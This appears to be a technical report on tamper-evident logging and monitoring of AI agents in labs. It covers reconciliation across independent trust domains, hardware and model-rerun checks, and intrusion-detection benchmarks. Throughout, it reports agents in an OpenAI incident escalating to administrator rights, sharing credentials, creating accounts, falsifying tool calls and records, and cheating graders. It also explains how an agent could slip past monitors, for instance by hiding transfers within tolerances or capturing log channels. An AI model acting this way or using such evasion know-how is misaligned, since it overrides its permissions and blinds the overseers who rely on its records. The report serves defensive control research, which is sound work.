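| None | 45 GB | 5 GB | 10 GB | 60 GB | Totals match |
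| A | 5 GB | 5 GB | 10 GB | 60 GB | 40 GB missing |
| A and B | 5 GB | 45 GB | 10 GB | 60 GB | Totals match, but B appears to have sent the checkpoint |
| A and the gateway | 5 GB | 5 GB | 10 GB | 20 GB | Totals match, and the transfer disappears |

Three flows are unknown, so the lab has to protect three of the four counters, and any three will do. If it can protect only one, it should choose the gateway's. The lab would then know that 60 GB had left, though perhaps not which machine sent it.

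Byte counts never match exactly, because of retries, compression and the data networks add to each packet. The lab therefore has to allow for small differences, and Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit such a tolerance. If a lab sends 10 TB a day and ignores differences of up to 1%, a 40 GB checkpoint fits within the 100 GB allowance. Comparing counts for each machine and each hour would leave much less room to hide a transfer.

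The rule for time on accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, is looser. A job can't use more time than the chips were available, but it can use less, so an agent could run extra work on idle chips within its own allocation. To catch this, the lab has to measure idle time separately. A job with 100 chips for 24 hours has 2,400 chip-hours. If recorded work accounts for 2,100 and counters on the chips show 200 idle, something else used the remaining 100. The lab would have to keep both the scheduler's allocations and the counters out of the agent's reach, because an agent that could inflate the idle figure could hide the extra work.

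### Missing channels and missing domains

The detection condition is only as reliable as two lists, either of which can be wrong: the channels that record each event and the channels an agent could capture together.

If no channel covers an event, O(e) is empty, and an agent can hide the event without capturing anything. Adding other channels that don't cover the event doesn't help. A lab should therefore test each action it fears and see which channels record it. It can't test actions that nobody has thought of. OpenAI ran its package mirror to supply software, and a list of the mirror's expected events would probably not have included agents leaving each other notes. Byte counts can help catch unforeseen actions because they cover any large transfer, regardless of which program made it or why.

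Agents can also combine their access, even if they don't run at the same time. At OpenAI, agents shared credentials and discoveries, and one used administrator rights that another had obtained. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the mirror and used it to regain administrator rights there.

A lab should therefore treat all the agents in one environment as a single adversary that has everything any of them could obtain. The risk grows with the number of agents. If each of 300 agents independently had a 1% chance of gaining some kind of access, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 95%.

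In the repaired design, agents that pooled two of the three kinds of access still couldn't hide the copy made from the agent's machine, because they would control only two of the three records of that copy. But the lab could no longer decide which account was true. It also couldn't count on detecting the other two events, since each leaves records in only two domains.

When agents hold two kinds of access, a lab would need records of every event from five separate domains to decide which account is true. Few labs are likely to run five sets of logs under five sets of administrators. A more realistic aim is to record each serious event in three domains, which is enough to detect a false account, and then investigate to settle what happened.

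Unknown vulnerabilities are the hardest problem, because they create trust domains that aren't on the list. The agents at OpenAI found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in the mirror's software. In the repaired design, the storage log and the flow log have separate administrators, but if they use the same collection software, one flaw in that software could give an agent control of both again. The lab would then have applied correct mathematics to the wrong sets.

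A lab can add a domain for every component that several logs share, such as an operating system, a backup tool or a cloud account. It can also check whether it would still detect tampering if any two of its listed domains turned out to be the same domain. This is the same calculation as for agents that pool two kinds of access, and it finds the same weak points, the download and the model's request.

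OpenAI now recommends "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for each security objective, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. This is sensible, but controls can lose their independence without anyone noticing. OpenAI also warns that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. For example, if someone gives the flow log's administrator access to the storage log to cover for a colleague on holiday, the original flaw in the five-channel design returns. Software can recompute the capturable sets whenever permissions change, but it will find only access that people have granted, not access an agent could gain through an unknown vulnerability.

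## Which records in an AI lab can be kept out of an agent's reach?

To apply the counting conditions, a lab needs to list its records and everyone who could change them. Most labs already run suitable systems for billing, debugging or managing the network.

Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that a lab should treat the systems that record and display an agent's work as security-critical infrastructure. Monitoring an adversarial agent helps only if the agent can't subvert the monitoring. The lab should also treat everything the agent produces, including its transcript and reasoning, as untrusted input, meaning data an attacker may have written.

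Software has to store and display untrusted input without carrying out any instructions in it. At OpenAI, some agents printed output meant to mislead the grader, and some tried to put malicious code into the evaluator's container. A transcript viewer that acts on formatting codes could hide a line from the reader, and a language model that screens transcripts could follow an instruction planted in one. A lab should therefore keep the original bytes of every record and have its viewers display unusual characters as plain text.

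Rein thinks current agents are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, but this may not last. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### The model's servers, the hypervisor and the network card

The model servers' copy of requests and replies includes the tool outputs that the harness sends back. It also survives compaction, in which a harness replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary. OpenAI found that some agents abused compaction when they tried to tamper with their records. A kernel recorder on the agent's machine can copy the same traffic, but the one Bao and colleagues built keeps only about 128 KiB of each captured record.

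A harness usually resends the whole conversation with every request, so saving only the new text takes much less storage than saving every request in full. Suppose a run makes 100 calls and its conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At four bytes a token, saving every request in full takes about 20 MB, while saving only the new text takes 0.4 MB. For 100,000 runs a day, the daily totals are 2 TB and 40 GB. If the lab saves only new text, the server should check that the earlier part of each request hasn't changed, and save the whole request if it has.

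The server's copy contains the model's requests and the results the harness reported back. If something in the container returns false output, the server stores it.

A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, is closer to the events. It can inspect a virtual machine's memory and log its disk and network operations even after an agent has taken over everything inside it. That would have been useful at OpenAI on 9 July, when two agents separately gained administrator rights on the virtual machines around their containers. But the hypervisor handles raw memory and disk blocks, which other software has to translate into processes and files. Existing inspection systems also either compete with the virtual machines for processor time or perform poorly, according to *BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, 2025).

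BlueGuard moves this work to a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor that is physically separate from the host's. The card reads the host's memory directly, so it can also inspect machines that have no hypervisor. In tests, it detected changes 4.3 times faster than earlier work and monitored tens of virtual machines at once without slowing the host. NVIDIA makes the card and employed eight of the nine researchers, so an independent test would be useful.

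NVIDIA's Argus is another service of this kind. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v3.0.0*, it reports new processes, certain suspicious remote connections, and fingerprints of running programs and the libraries they load. In the checkpoint example, the lab could use the fingerprint to check whether the helper was one of its own programs. That version supports only Linux on one family of processors, and NVIDIA had tested it with only one hypervisor.

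Memory inspection may miss a program that starts and finishes between two inspections, and an agent that controls the kernel may be able to alter the data the card reads. Requests sent over the network are harder to hide from the card. *SADRA* (2026), a design for access control in data centres, puts its checks on such cards because every remote request passes through them and the host can't change their state. A lab could use the same kind of card to log every request to shared storage.

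### Networks, cloud accounts and storage

Network flow records take few resources to collect and can be gathered without relying on the machines involved, but small messages can go unnoticed in them among ordinary traffic. In one case that Rein cites, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until two and a half hours after that. Byte counts are a poor way to find such messages, so a lab should also log name lookups.

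The control plane is the part of a cloud service that creates machines, accounts, permissions and network routes. Its log can show when an agent is extending its own access. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents created public entry points in the company's cloud that potentially exposed some internal systems to the internet, and responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The cloud provider writes the control plane log, but a customer's administrator can often stop or redirect the customer's copy. The log also doesn't show what happens inside a machine.

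Storage access logs are the most direct evidence of a copied checkpoint, especially if the storage service makes the copy internally. Providers often log administrative changes by default but charge extra to log every read and write. A lab can limit the cost by logging every access to model weights and only some access to less sensitive data.

These logs identify an account, which helps little if many agents share it. At OpenAI, many research workloads shared one credential for the package mirror by design. The company removed that credential from new workloads after the outage in early July. If each run has its own short-lived credential, the storage log can identify the run without relying on anything the agent wrote.

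### Bills, power meters and other companies

A provider's bill is a fairly independent record of use. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for running public models and used a substantial amount of credit. The provider's record of that spending was outside the attackers' normal reach, as it would be for an agent with a stolen key. But billing data may arrive hours or days late, and a small theft can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

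Electricity meters can reveal unrecorded computing. Suppose an AI chip draws 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle. If an agent secretly runs a job on eight idle chips, the rack's meter should show about 4.8 kilowatts of extra power while the scheduler still lists those chips as idle. Copying a file uses too little power to be noticeable on the meter. The building's staff usually run the meters, so an agent with the cluster's credentials may not be able to change the readings.

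Logs at other companies are usually even harder for the agent to reach, and Hugging Face's records were essential to explaining the July attack. But a lab can't decide what another company records or how soon it will share those records. The lab can ask for minimum retention periods in its contracts with cloud and software suppliers.

| Channel | Main use | Main gap | Who could alter it | Main cost |
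|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model servers | What the model read and wrote | What its commands actually did | Server administrators | Storage for text |
| Hypervisor | Activity inside a captured virtual machine | Meaning of raw memory and disk data | Host administrators | Processor time |
| Network card | Host memory and remote requests | Short-lived local programs | Card administrators | Special hardware |
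| Network flows | Size and destination of transfers | Content | Network administrators | Storage |
| Cloud control plane | New accounts, machines and permissions | Activity inside machines | Provider; customer's administrators can often stop exports | Analysts' time |
| Storage log | Reads, writes and internal copies | Purpose, and often the run responsible | Storage administrators | Fees and volume |
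| Bills and power | Unrecorded spending or computing | Small or brief use | Provider or building staff | Delay |
| Other companies | Activity after it leaves the lab | Anything they don't log | Those companies | Slow access |

### Rerunning the model

A lab can check whether a recorded reply came from the stated model by running the recorded prompt through a trusted copy of that model and comparing the two replies. An agent can't edit the new reply in advance, because it doesn't exist until someone runs the check. But the prompt, weights and settings have to come from records the agent couldn't change.

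Comparing the old reply with a new one would cause many false alarms. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose its most likely next token.

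Each token influences the next, so one changed token can make everything after it diverge (*IMMACULATE*, 2026). *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared five model-running programs with a reference and found that reasoning models diverged much earlier than standard ones. Most agents also write out long chains of thought, as reasoning models do, so free reruns would be particularly unhelpful for them.

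DiFR avoids this problem by feeding the recorded reply back into the model. At each position, the verifier works out which token the model should have chosen given the recorded text so far, so a difference at one position doesn't change the text used to check the next.

The method also uses the random seed from the original run. For each possible next token, the model calculates a score called a logit. Many systems add random noise to each logit and choose the token with the highest total. A seed fixes the noise, so the verifier can reproduce it. If ℓ(i) is the logit of token i, g(i) is its noise and T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, then

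total(i) = ℓ(i) + T × g(i)

DiFR's score for a recorded token is the highest total minus that token's total. Suppose T is 1 and an agent's next word could be "list", "copy" or "print".

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| copy | 2.9 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0 |
| print | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 3.6 |

The model should have chosen "copy". If someone changed the record to "list", a test that ignored the seed would not flag the change, since "list" has the highest logit. A test that uses the seed gives a difference of 0.6. Rounding errors usually change a choice only when two totals are nearly equal, so unaltered records mostly score 0. In the DiFR tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

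Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested for faults that affect a whole run, such as a provider secretly using quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. With 300 output tokens, DiFR distinguished a model with 4-bit numbers from the original with an AUC above 0.999, meaning a randomly chosen faulty sample would score worse than a randomly chosen honest one more than 99.9% of the time. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one model, differences between two types of chip made it hard to tell whether someone had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

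These rates don't measure how well DiFR would find a single altered command in a long transcript. Averaging over hundreds of tokens could hide the change, and one token rarely provides enough evidence. A lab should score each reply separately and give extra weight to large differences. Karvonen and colleagues tried such weighting and found modest gains for some rare faults.

An AI lab has an easier task than the customers DiFR was partly designed for, because it controls the original servers. It can require an exact match if it uses the same type of chip, the same software, and calculations that don't depend on the number of other requests. A model can process recorded text about three to five times as fast as it generates new text, so checking every reply would take roughly 20% to 33% of the computing needed to generate the replies, plus the computing needed to read the prompts. A lab could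 check all replies from its riskiest runs and a sample of the rest.

### Fingerprints and proofs of the calculation

Another approach saves a fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing text. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about twice the size of the text. In its own tests, it detected changes to the model, prompt or numerical precision with 100% accuracy and no false positives. Karvonen and colleagues counter that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect minor changes such as quantization. Their version, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 using two output tokens.

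For detecting tampering, a more serious weakness of both kinds of fingerprint is that they show that the model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. Someone could write any text, run it through the model and save a valid fingerprint of the result. An agent that could submit requests and replace stored records might be able to do this, so a lab should use the seed check as well.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies recomputation to training as well as to ordinary use. It found that 32-bit arithmetic reduced numerical error in checks of model outputs by three to four orders of magnitude compared with a common 16-bit format, which leaves a forger less room to hide a change. Errors grew when the verifier had to recompute longer stretches between saved fingerprints, so a lab has to balance accuracy against the overhead of saving more fingerprints.

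A protected processor can check some of another chip's calculations without repeating them. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) tested this on attention, a central step in language models, and found that checking an ordinary AI chip's results was about 11 to 20 times faster than recalculating them on the protected processor.

Cryptographic proofs offer stronger guarantees but are still too slow for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a fairly small model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by locking in a record of the computation and then proving only a sample of the model's layers. The record can still contain invalid results in the layers that aren't checked.

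None of these methods tests what the agent's tools did. The falsified calls at OpenAI would probably have passed, because the model's next reply followed from the false output it received. In the checkpoint example, recomputation could show that someone had replaced a reply asking for the copy, but not that a command listed as a test run had started the helper.

### Reading the model's internal activity

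Monitors can also look for signs of deception or other intentions in a model's activations, which provide a record that the agent doesn't write. If the agent leaves a plan out of its written reasoning, its activations might still show signs of it. These readings would be especially useful when an effect is unexplained, since outside records rarely show why an agent acted.

The lab's model servers produce the activation readings, so an agent that took over the servers could alter the readings as well as the stored requests and replies. A model might also learn to keep telltale patterns out of its activations, particularly if training rewarded it for avoiding detection by the monitor.

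Storing all the activations of a model with 8,192 two-byte numbers per token in each of 80 layers would take about 1.3 MB per token, or 130 GB for a run of 100,000 tokens. The lab can save space by keeping only the monitor's scores and recalculating the activations later from the recorded text. Before recalculating them, it should use the seed check to confirm that the text is genuine, because false text would produce misleading activations.

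A monitor's reading is also only an estimate of what the model was doing. A lab can reasonably use such monitors to decide which runs to investigate, but it shouldn't treat an alarm as proof that an agent tampered with its records.

### What OpenAI is changing

OpenAI plans to apply a common monitoring baseline across its research systems, covering identities and permissions, networks and the control plane. It is adding sensors on host machines to detect unusual workloads and attempts to gain higher privileges. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when touched, and automated probers that regularly test its controls.

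Approved network connections will have checks for intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes. OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of model reasoning and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If they can't conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity.

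These changes address several of the failures in July, when alarms came from scattered systems and responders didn't connect them. The tripwires should be especially useful. The agents readily tried credentials they found, so they would probably have tried a decoy credential that no legitimate program uses.

The plan's monitoring section lists new sensors and alerts but doesn't describe how OpenAI will stop an agent from altering the records they produce. An agent that gains administrator rights on its own host may also be able to compromise a sensor running there. OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere in its report that models may attack the controls directly, so it may have protections that it hasn't published.

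### A design for a mid-sized cluster

A lab with 500 machines and 100,000 agent runs a day could keep the harness and transcripts off the machines that run agents' commands, and assign the model servers, storage service and network to three different groups of administrators. It could also give every run its own credential. A program on an agent's machine that copied a checkpoint would then leave records in the kernel, storage and network logs, which span at least three trust domains.

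Every source would keep its own log for a month and send a second copy to an archive run by the security team. If the archive held the only copies, every channel would be in one trust domain, because anyone with access to the archive administrators' account could alter the records from all of them. The archive should also have its own sign-in system, so it doesn't depend on the lab's main identity service.

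Logs would travel to the archive over a one-way link. The strictest kind is a data diode, hardware that can send data in only one direction, so an agent in the cluster can't send commands to the archive and read its replies. A cheaper option is a credential that can add entries but can't read, change or delete them. The credential's limits hold only if the software enforcing them has no exploitable flaws, and the package mirror at OpenAI had at least one.

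A data diode can't return a confirmation, so the harness must get confirmation another way that its entry is safely stored before it runs a tool call. The harness could send the entry to a small relay machine that saves it, sends back a confirmation and then forwards the entry through the diode. The relay should run nothing else and have its own administrators. Numbering the entries would let the archive detect losses on the one-way link.

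The archive would save the original bytes before any other software tried to interpret them, so the evidence would survive even though a malformed entry might crash the search system. Write-once storage would stop even the archive's administrators from deleting entries before a set date. An outside witness would sign the archive's latest fingerprint every few minutes. The lab should also restrict who can close the storage account, because closing it may bypass the retention rule.

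An agent could still fill the archive with useless entries, which nobody could delete until their retention period ended. Each source therefore needs a quota and an alarm for unusual volume. When a source reaches its quota, the lab should pause the workload producing the entries, since dropping new entries would let an agent create gaps in the record.

### Planted events

The lab can test whether the separate channels are working by scheduling harmless actions and checking that every expected record arrives.

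| Planted event | Records that should arrive |
|---|---|
| A program on an agent's machine copies a dummy checkpoint | Kernel, storage and network records |
| The storage service copies a dummy checkpoint internally | Storage log; network card's record of the request |
| A model runs a small marked program | Model servers' copy, transcript and kernel record |
| An administrator's script creates and deletes a powerless account | Control-plane log |
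| A machine sends random data to an outside address owned by the lab | Kernel record, network card and gateway |
| A job runs on a few idle chips | Scheduler record, chip counters and power meter |

An hourly test would quickly reveal a channel that had stopped completely. A channel that randomly lost 5% of its entries would take longer to find. The chance that at least one of 24 test entries would go missing in a day is

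1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

and over three days it rises to about 97%. The lab has to include every important type of event. OpenAI's customer audit logs lost only events from one service for about three months, so a test that used other services would have missed the fault.

Planted events also make negative findings more credible. OpenAI found that an agent had replaced a trusted container image in the package mirror, but found no evidence that any internal workload had downloaded or run the replacement. This kind of finding is much stronger if the lab can show that test downloads during the same period all appeared in the log.

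The tests are less informative about an agent that already controls a channel, since it could report every planted event and hide only the real ones. The lab can make this harder by running tests at random times, through the same accounts and containers as ordinary work, and by keeping the schedule in the archive, where agents can't read it. The lab should also run a few tests by hand, because an agent that finds the testing program could learn to recognise the program's actions.

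### Storage, delay, research speed and privacy

The kernel records would take up most of the archive. For illustration, if each of the 500 machines produced 5 GB of compressed kernel records a day, keeping them for 30 days would take 75 TB. If all other channels together produced 100 GB a day, keeping their records for a year would take about 37 TB. To save space, a lab could keep kernel records longer only for runs with access to model weights or other sensitive systems.

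The relay would hardly delay tool calls, but the lab would still have to send kernel records in batches, leaving them unprotected for a short time. The separate logging device that Ahmad and colleagues built shortens this time, and a lab might use such devices only for the machines that handle its model weights.

Restrictions and false alarms would probably hinder research the most. Separate credentials take time to set up, and researchers lose some of the freedom to fix a broken run themselves. OpenAI's rule of pausing a run unless staff can rule out a problem within 30 minutes is sensible for severe alerts, but it would make research nearly impossible if it applied to a thousand routine mismatches a day.

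The records would also reveal a lot about staff. Researchers use the same models and clusters as the agents, so the archive could contain their questions to a coding assistant, their working hours and the files they open. NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v3.2.0* states that Argus does not violate privacy because it reads only kernel structures. That avoids copying documents, but a list of someone's programs and connections can still be revealing.

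A lab could record all activity on agents' accounts but only times, account names and file names for staff. It could also replace staff names with codes, give the key matching codes to names to a team that can't search the archive, and log every search. But an agent that stole a researcher's credential would then be recorded in less detail. For access to model weights, that risk is great enough to justify recording staff as fully as agents.

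### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply mostly to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 require providers of these systems, and organisations that use them, to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise.

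These articles don't require records to be tamper-evident. An ordinary file that an administrator could edit might meet Article 12 if it recorded the right events. Article 15 does require high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator might argue that this sometimes requires protected logs, but the article has no explicit requirement for them. It is also unclear whether an agent tampering with its own records would count as a third party.

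The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, so Article 12 would not normally apply to an internal evaluation like the checkpoint run. Under Article 55, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must document and report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Tamper-evident logs would help with both, but Article 55 doesn't specify how a company should keep its records.

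## How well do these methods find covert actions in tests?

A lab that built the cluster described above would still not know how often it would catch an agent hiding something. The closest evidence comes from provenance-based intrusion detection, in which software searches a provenance graph for signs of a break-in. Researchers have tested these detectors for years, mostly on recordings of attacks that people staged.

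Expectations were once very high. In 2018, *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* called provenance "the ideal data" for detecting intrusions and described graph analysis as the ultimate route to complete security coverage. Thomas Pasquier, one of CamFlow's developers, co-wrote that paper and later co-wrote some of the strongest criticism of the field.

### The DARPA exercises

Most tests use data from Transparent Computing, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. In its exercises, one team attacked a group of computers while others defended them. Recorders on the computers logged processes, files and network connections, with the time and type of each interaction. *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) provides these recordings in a standard form. The third and fifth exercises each cover five computers. *PIDSMAKER* also includes data from three Windows computers in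 OpTC, a related DARPA collection, with one attack on each.

Most recent detectors learn from a period without attacks by predicting some part of the graph, such as which type of system call connects two nodes. In the test period, they score each event by how wrong the prediction was and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. This approach doesn't require anyone to describe attacks in advance, but it can raise false alarms when harmless activity is new.

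Three systems show how the field developed. HOLMES (2019) uses rules to find suspicious activity and connects it into a scenario that follows the usual stages of an attack. UNICORN (2020) summarises the provenance graph as histograms and compares them with those from normal operation. KAIROS (2024) uses a neural network to model how the graph changes over time, and scores each event.

Provenance-based detectors often had excellent published results, but Bilot and Pasquier (2025) argue in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* that many claims of near-perfect detection rates depended on a generous definition of success.

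### What counts as a hit

DARPA described its attacks in writing, so researchers had to decide for themselves which nodes in the graph were malicious. Bilot and Pasquier found three common shortcuts, all of which also label innocent nodes as malicious. The table applies them to the simplified eight-node kernel log of the checkpoint copy.

| Labelling rule | Nodes it labels malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|
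| Only nodes that took part | Helper, copy | 2 |
| Neighbourhood: everything within two steps of those nodes | All except the library | 7 |
| Source: everything descended from a starting node, here the shell | All except the original checkpoint | 7 |
| Batch: everything active in the same period | All | 8 |

A detector that flagged only the test runner would score a hit under any of the three shortcuts, although the test runner did nothing wrong. An analyst who received that alarm would still have to find the helper.

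Bilot, Pasquier and their colleagues compared the written descriptions of the DARPA data with the logs by hand. They found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes in each dataset, where earlier work had labelled thousands. Most existing detectors did badly under these stricter labels.

### Why companies rarely used these detectors

In *Are we there yet?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten managers of security teams, surveyed 48 security engineers, reviewed 20 published systems and measured three of those systems on industrial data. All ten managers thought provenance-based tools were more effective than conventional ones, mainly because an analyst can see how alarms are connected. Four of the managers already used or developed such a tool.

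Most of the managers saw operating cost as the main barrier, ahead of accuracy. All ten complained about the load on monitored machines, and seven about false alarms. Auditd, a standard Linux logging tool, could add up to 821% to a program's running time. Some detectors needed more than 200 MB of memory per monitored machine, ten times what the industry expected. Nineteen of the 20 published systems collected data with third-party software and did not account for the load it caused.

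The detectors also made a lot of work for analysts. Some raised fewer false alarms but gave analysts a huge graph to inspect with each alarm, while others produced easy-to-read graphs but raised too many false alarms. Few researchers had tried to reduce both problems together.

The load on machines may now be a smaller problem. The recorders built for AI agents slowed tasks by no more than 8% in their developers' tests, although the 821% slowdown was a worst case and came from different tasks. *SYSARMOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a provenance-based system that a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security has put into use. The system runs fixed rules separately from slower learned detectors, so the detectors don't delay alarms from the rules. It still collects data with auditd, but limits the load by recording only selected events. A lab that did the same would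 have to make sure those events covered everything it feared an agent might do.

### Eight detectors under the same conditions

Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight leading detectors, including KAIROS, in a single framework. They tuned all eight the same way and ran them on nine DARPA datasets with the same labels. The experiments took more than 453 days of computing time.

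The comparison exposed nine weaknesses in how researchers had built and tested detectors. Some systems had learned from the test data. Researchers had often tuned their own system carefully but left competing systems on default settings. Results could also vary widely between runs of the same detector with the same settings, which a paper reporting a single run would not show.

To compare the detectors, the researchers introduced a measure called attack detection precision. It reflects how many innocent nodes an analyst would have to check before finding at least one node from every attack. Suppose a recording contains three attacks. If a detector's three most suspicious nodes come from three different attacks, it gets the maximum score of 1. If its top two nodes come from two of the attacks but the next 27 are innocent, it finds the third attack only at the 30th node. Precision at that point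 is 3 out of 30, or 10%, which lowers the score.

Only two detectors found every attack with high precision, and both came from the critics' own group. One was Orthrus, which uses a graph neural network. The other, Velox, is much simpler. It predicts which system call connects two nodes from the text attached to them, such as file paths, command lines and network addresses. Velox matched Orthrus while using far less time and memory.

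If names alone are enough to find the attacks, either elaborate graph models add little or the attacks were too easy to spot. Bilot and Pasquier take the second possibility seriously, citing work showing that some of DARPA's background activity was synthetic and that the attacks stood out too much.

Either explanation is a problem for using Velox on agents. An agent chooses its own file names and writes its own commands, so it can easily make them look ordinary.

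### New attacks and real companies

Two studies in early 2026 used data other than DARPA's. In *Building Next-Generation Datasets for Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded two automated attacks and ran the same eight detectors on the recordings, which contained 20 and 44 malicious nodes. KAIROS and Velox raised no alarms on either. MAGIC and ThreaTrace found all 20 malicious nodes in the first recording but also raised 24,843 and 88,235 false alarms, respectively. Orthrus missed the first attack but found four of the 44 nodes in the second, with only seven false alarms.

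These results are weaker evidence against the detectors than they look, because there were only two attacks, both short, and Cai and colleagues left every detector on its default settings. Attack detection precision measures how well a detector ranks nodes, whereas this test also depended on each detector's alarm threshold. Velox may have ranked the malicious nodes highly and still raised no alarm because its threshold was too high. But a lab has to set a threshold before it knows what an attack will look like, so good ranking alone would not protect it.

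*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on data from customers of two commercial security services. The table gives the results as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random malicious node as more suspicious than a random innocent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Flash | KAIROS | MAGIC | NodLink | Orthrus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
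| Staged attack, trained on the same Windows machine | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Same attack, trained on another user's machine | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Real attack to mine cryptocurrency | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Real long-running theft of information | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

KAIROS normally flags whole periods of activity, so Xiao and colleagues had to adapt it to flag individual nodes. NodLink's scores cover only processes, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

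Detectors transferred poorly between machines. The average score fell from 0.87 to 0.60 when the training data came from a different Windows machine, and to 0.49 when they came from a Linux server. But on the Linux server, the average rose from 0.51 with its own training data to 0.64 with data from Windows, perhaps because the Windows data were more varied.

A detector can also have a high AUC and still be useless. Orthrus scored 0.97 on the staged attack, but at its default threshold found only one of the 44 malicious nodes. NodLink found 86% of the malicious processes in the mining attack but raised nearly 40,000 false alarms.

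Grouping NodLink's alarms by program would make them much more manageable. In one run, its roughly 67,000 alarms, true and false, came from only 433 distinct programs, because the same programs had run repeatedly. Xiao and colleagues developed a similar method that groups processes with similar behaviour and dismisses those that occur often. On another machine, it cut NodLink's false-alarm rate from about 25% to 10%. A lab should be careful about dismissing frequent behaviour, though. Hundreds of agents at OpenAI took part in the same attack, and such a filter might have dismissed their actions.

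### What carries over to AI agents

An agent's ordinary work is hard for these detectors because so much of it is new. The agent writes scripts nobody has run before, installs packages, starts and stops programs, and moves large files, often within minutes. Administrators and intruders both do many of the same things.

Xiao and colleagues measured how much activity on a machine was missing from the training data. In DARPA's third exercise, over 96% of processes had less than 20% unfamiliar activity. On a real company machine, only about 65% did, and in about a fifth of processes all the activity was unfamiliar. They also tested the five detectors on a machine where unknown processes appeared every day. With no attack under way, three of them flagged more than 23% of nodes or processes. AI agents would probably cause even more false alarms, since a coding agent may write a new program for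 every task.

Detectors that learn from past activity can also fail if that activity already included attacks or cheating. The information thief in Xiao and colleagues' data had broken in before anyone installed a detector, so the training data included the theft. NodLink still caught it because it was rare compared with normal work. But in the part of OpenAI's package mirror that held the message board, cheating was so common that a detector trained on the entries there would have treated it as normal. METR estimates from a sample that, excluding the agents' messages, over 90% of those entries came from agents cheating on cyber tasks and less than 5% looked like legitimate use.

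None of these tests measured reconciliation, which doesn't depend on an action looking unusual. If an agent copies a checkpoint with a standard command, an anomaly detector may not flag it, but the copy is still missing from the transcript. The DARPA data can't show how well reconciliation works, because human intruders don't supply a transcript of what they claim to have done. The poor results are therefore good evidence against relying on a model of normal behaviour for agents, but little evidence about reconciliation.

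Tests designed for agents have shown that AgentSight and similar systems can follow an agent's actions, but they haven't measured how often these systems would pick out a covert action from thousands of ordinary runs. Cai and colleagues used an AI agent as well as human volunteers to generate ordinary activity for their dataset, but they don't report how many false alarms the agent's activity caused.

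Wang and colleagues rated the benchmarks in their survey on abilities such as tracing evidence, checking tool use and following the history of memory items. None of the catalogue's 25 entries evaluates the complete provenance chain. The team had no independent second rater. Still, a lab can't use any of these benchmarks as is to measure how much covert activity its records would reveal.

### AI models as readers of logs

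Language models can interpret unfamiliar activity without first learning what is normal on a particular machine. In the mining attack, for example, the intruder encoded its commands to hide their meaning. Xiao and colleagues gave one of these commands to a language model, which decoded it and recognised that the command downloaded a known mining program.

METR's investigation at OpenAI is a much larger test of using models to read logs. METR staff used about $400,000 in free credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed other agents. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

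Nobody could have done this by hand in the time available. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. METR says human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the models' errors, but they could have reviewed only a tiny sample.

The analysis agents made serious errors. Besides missing some falsified tool calls, one left out a large amount of data from a draft figure, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain, because its staff could check only a small part of the work and often found it hard to follow.

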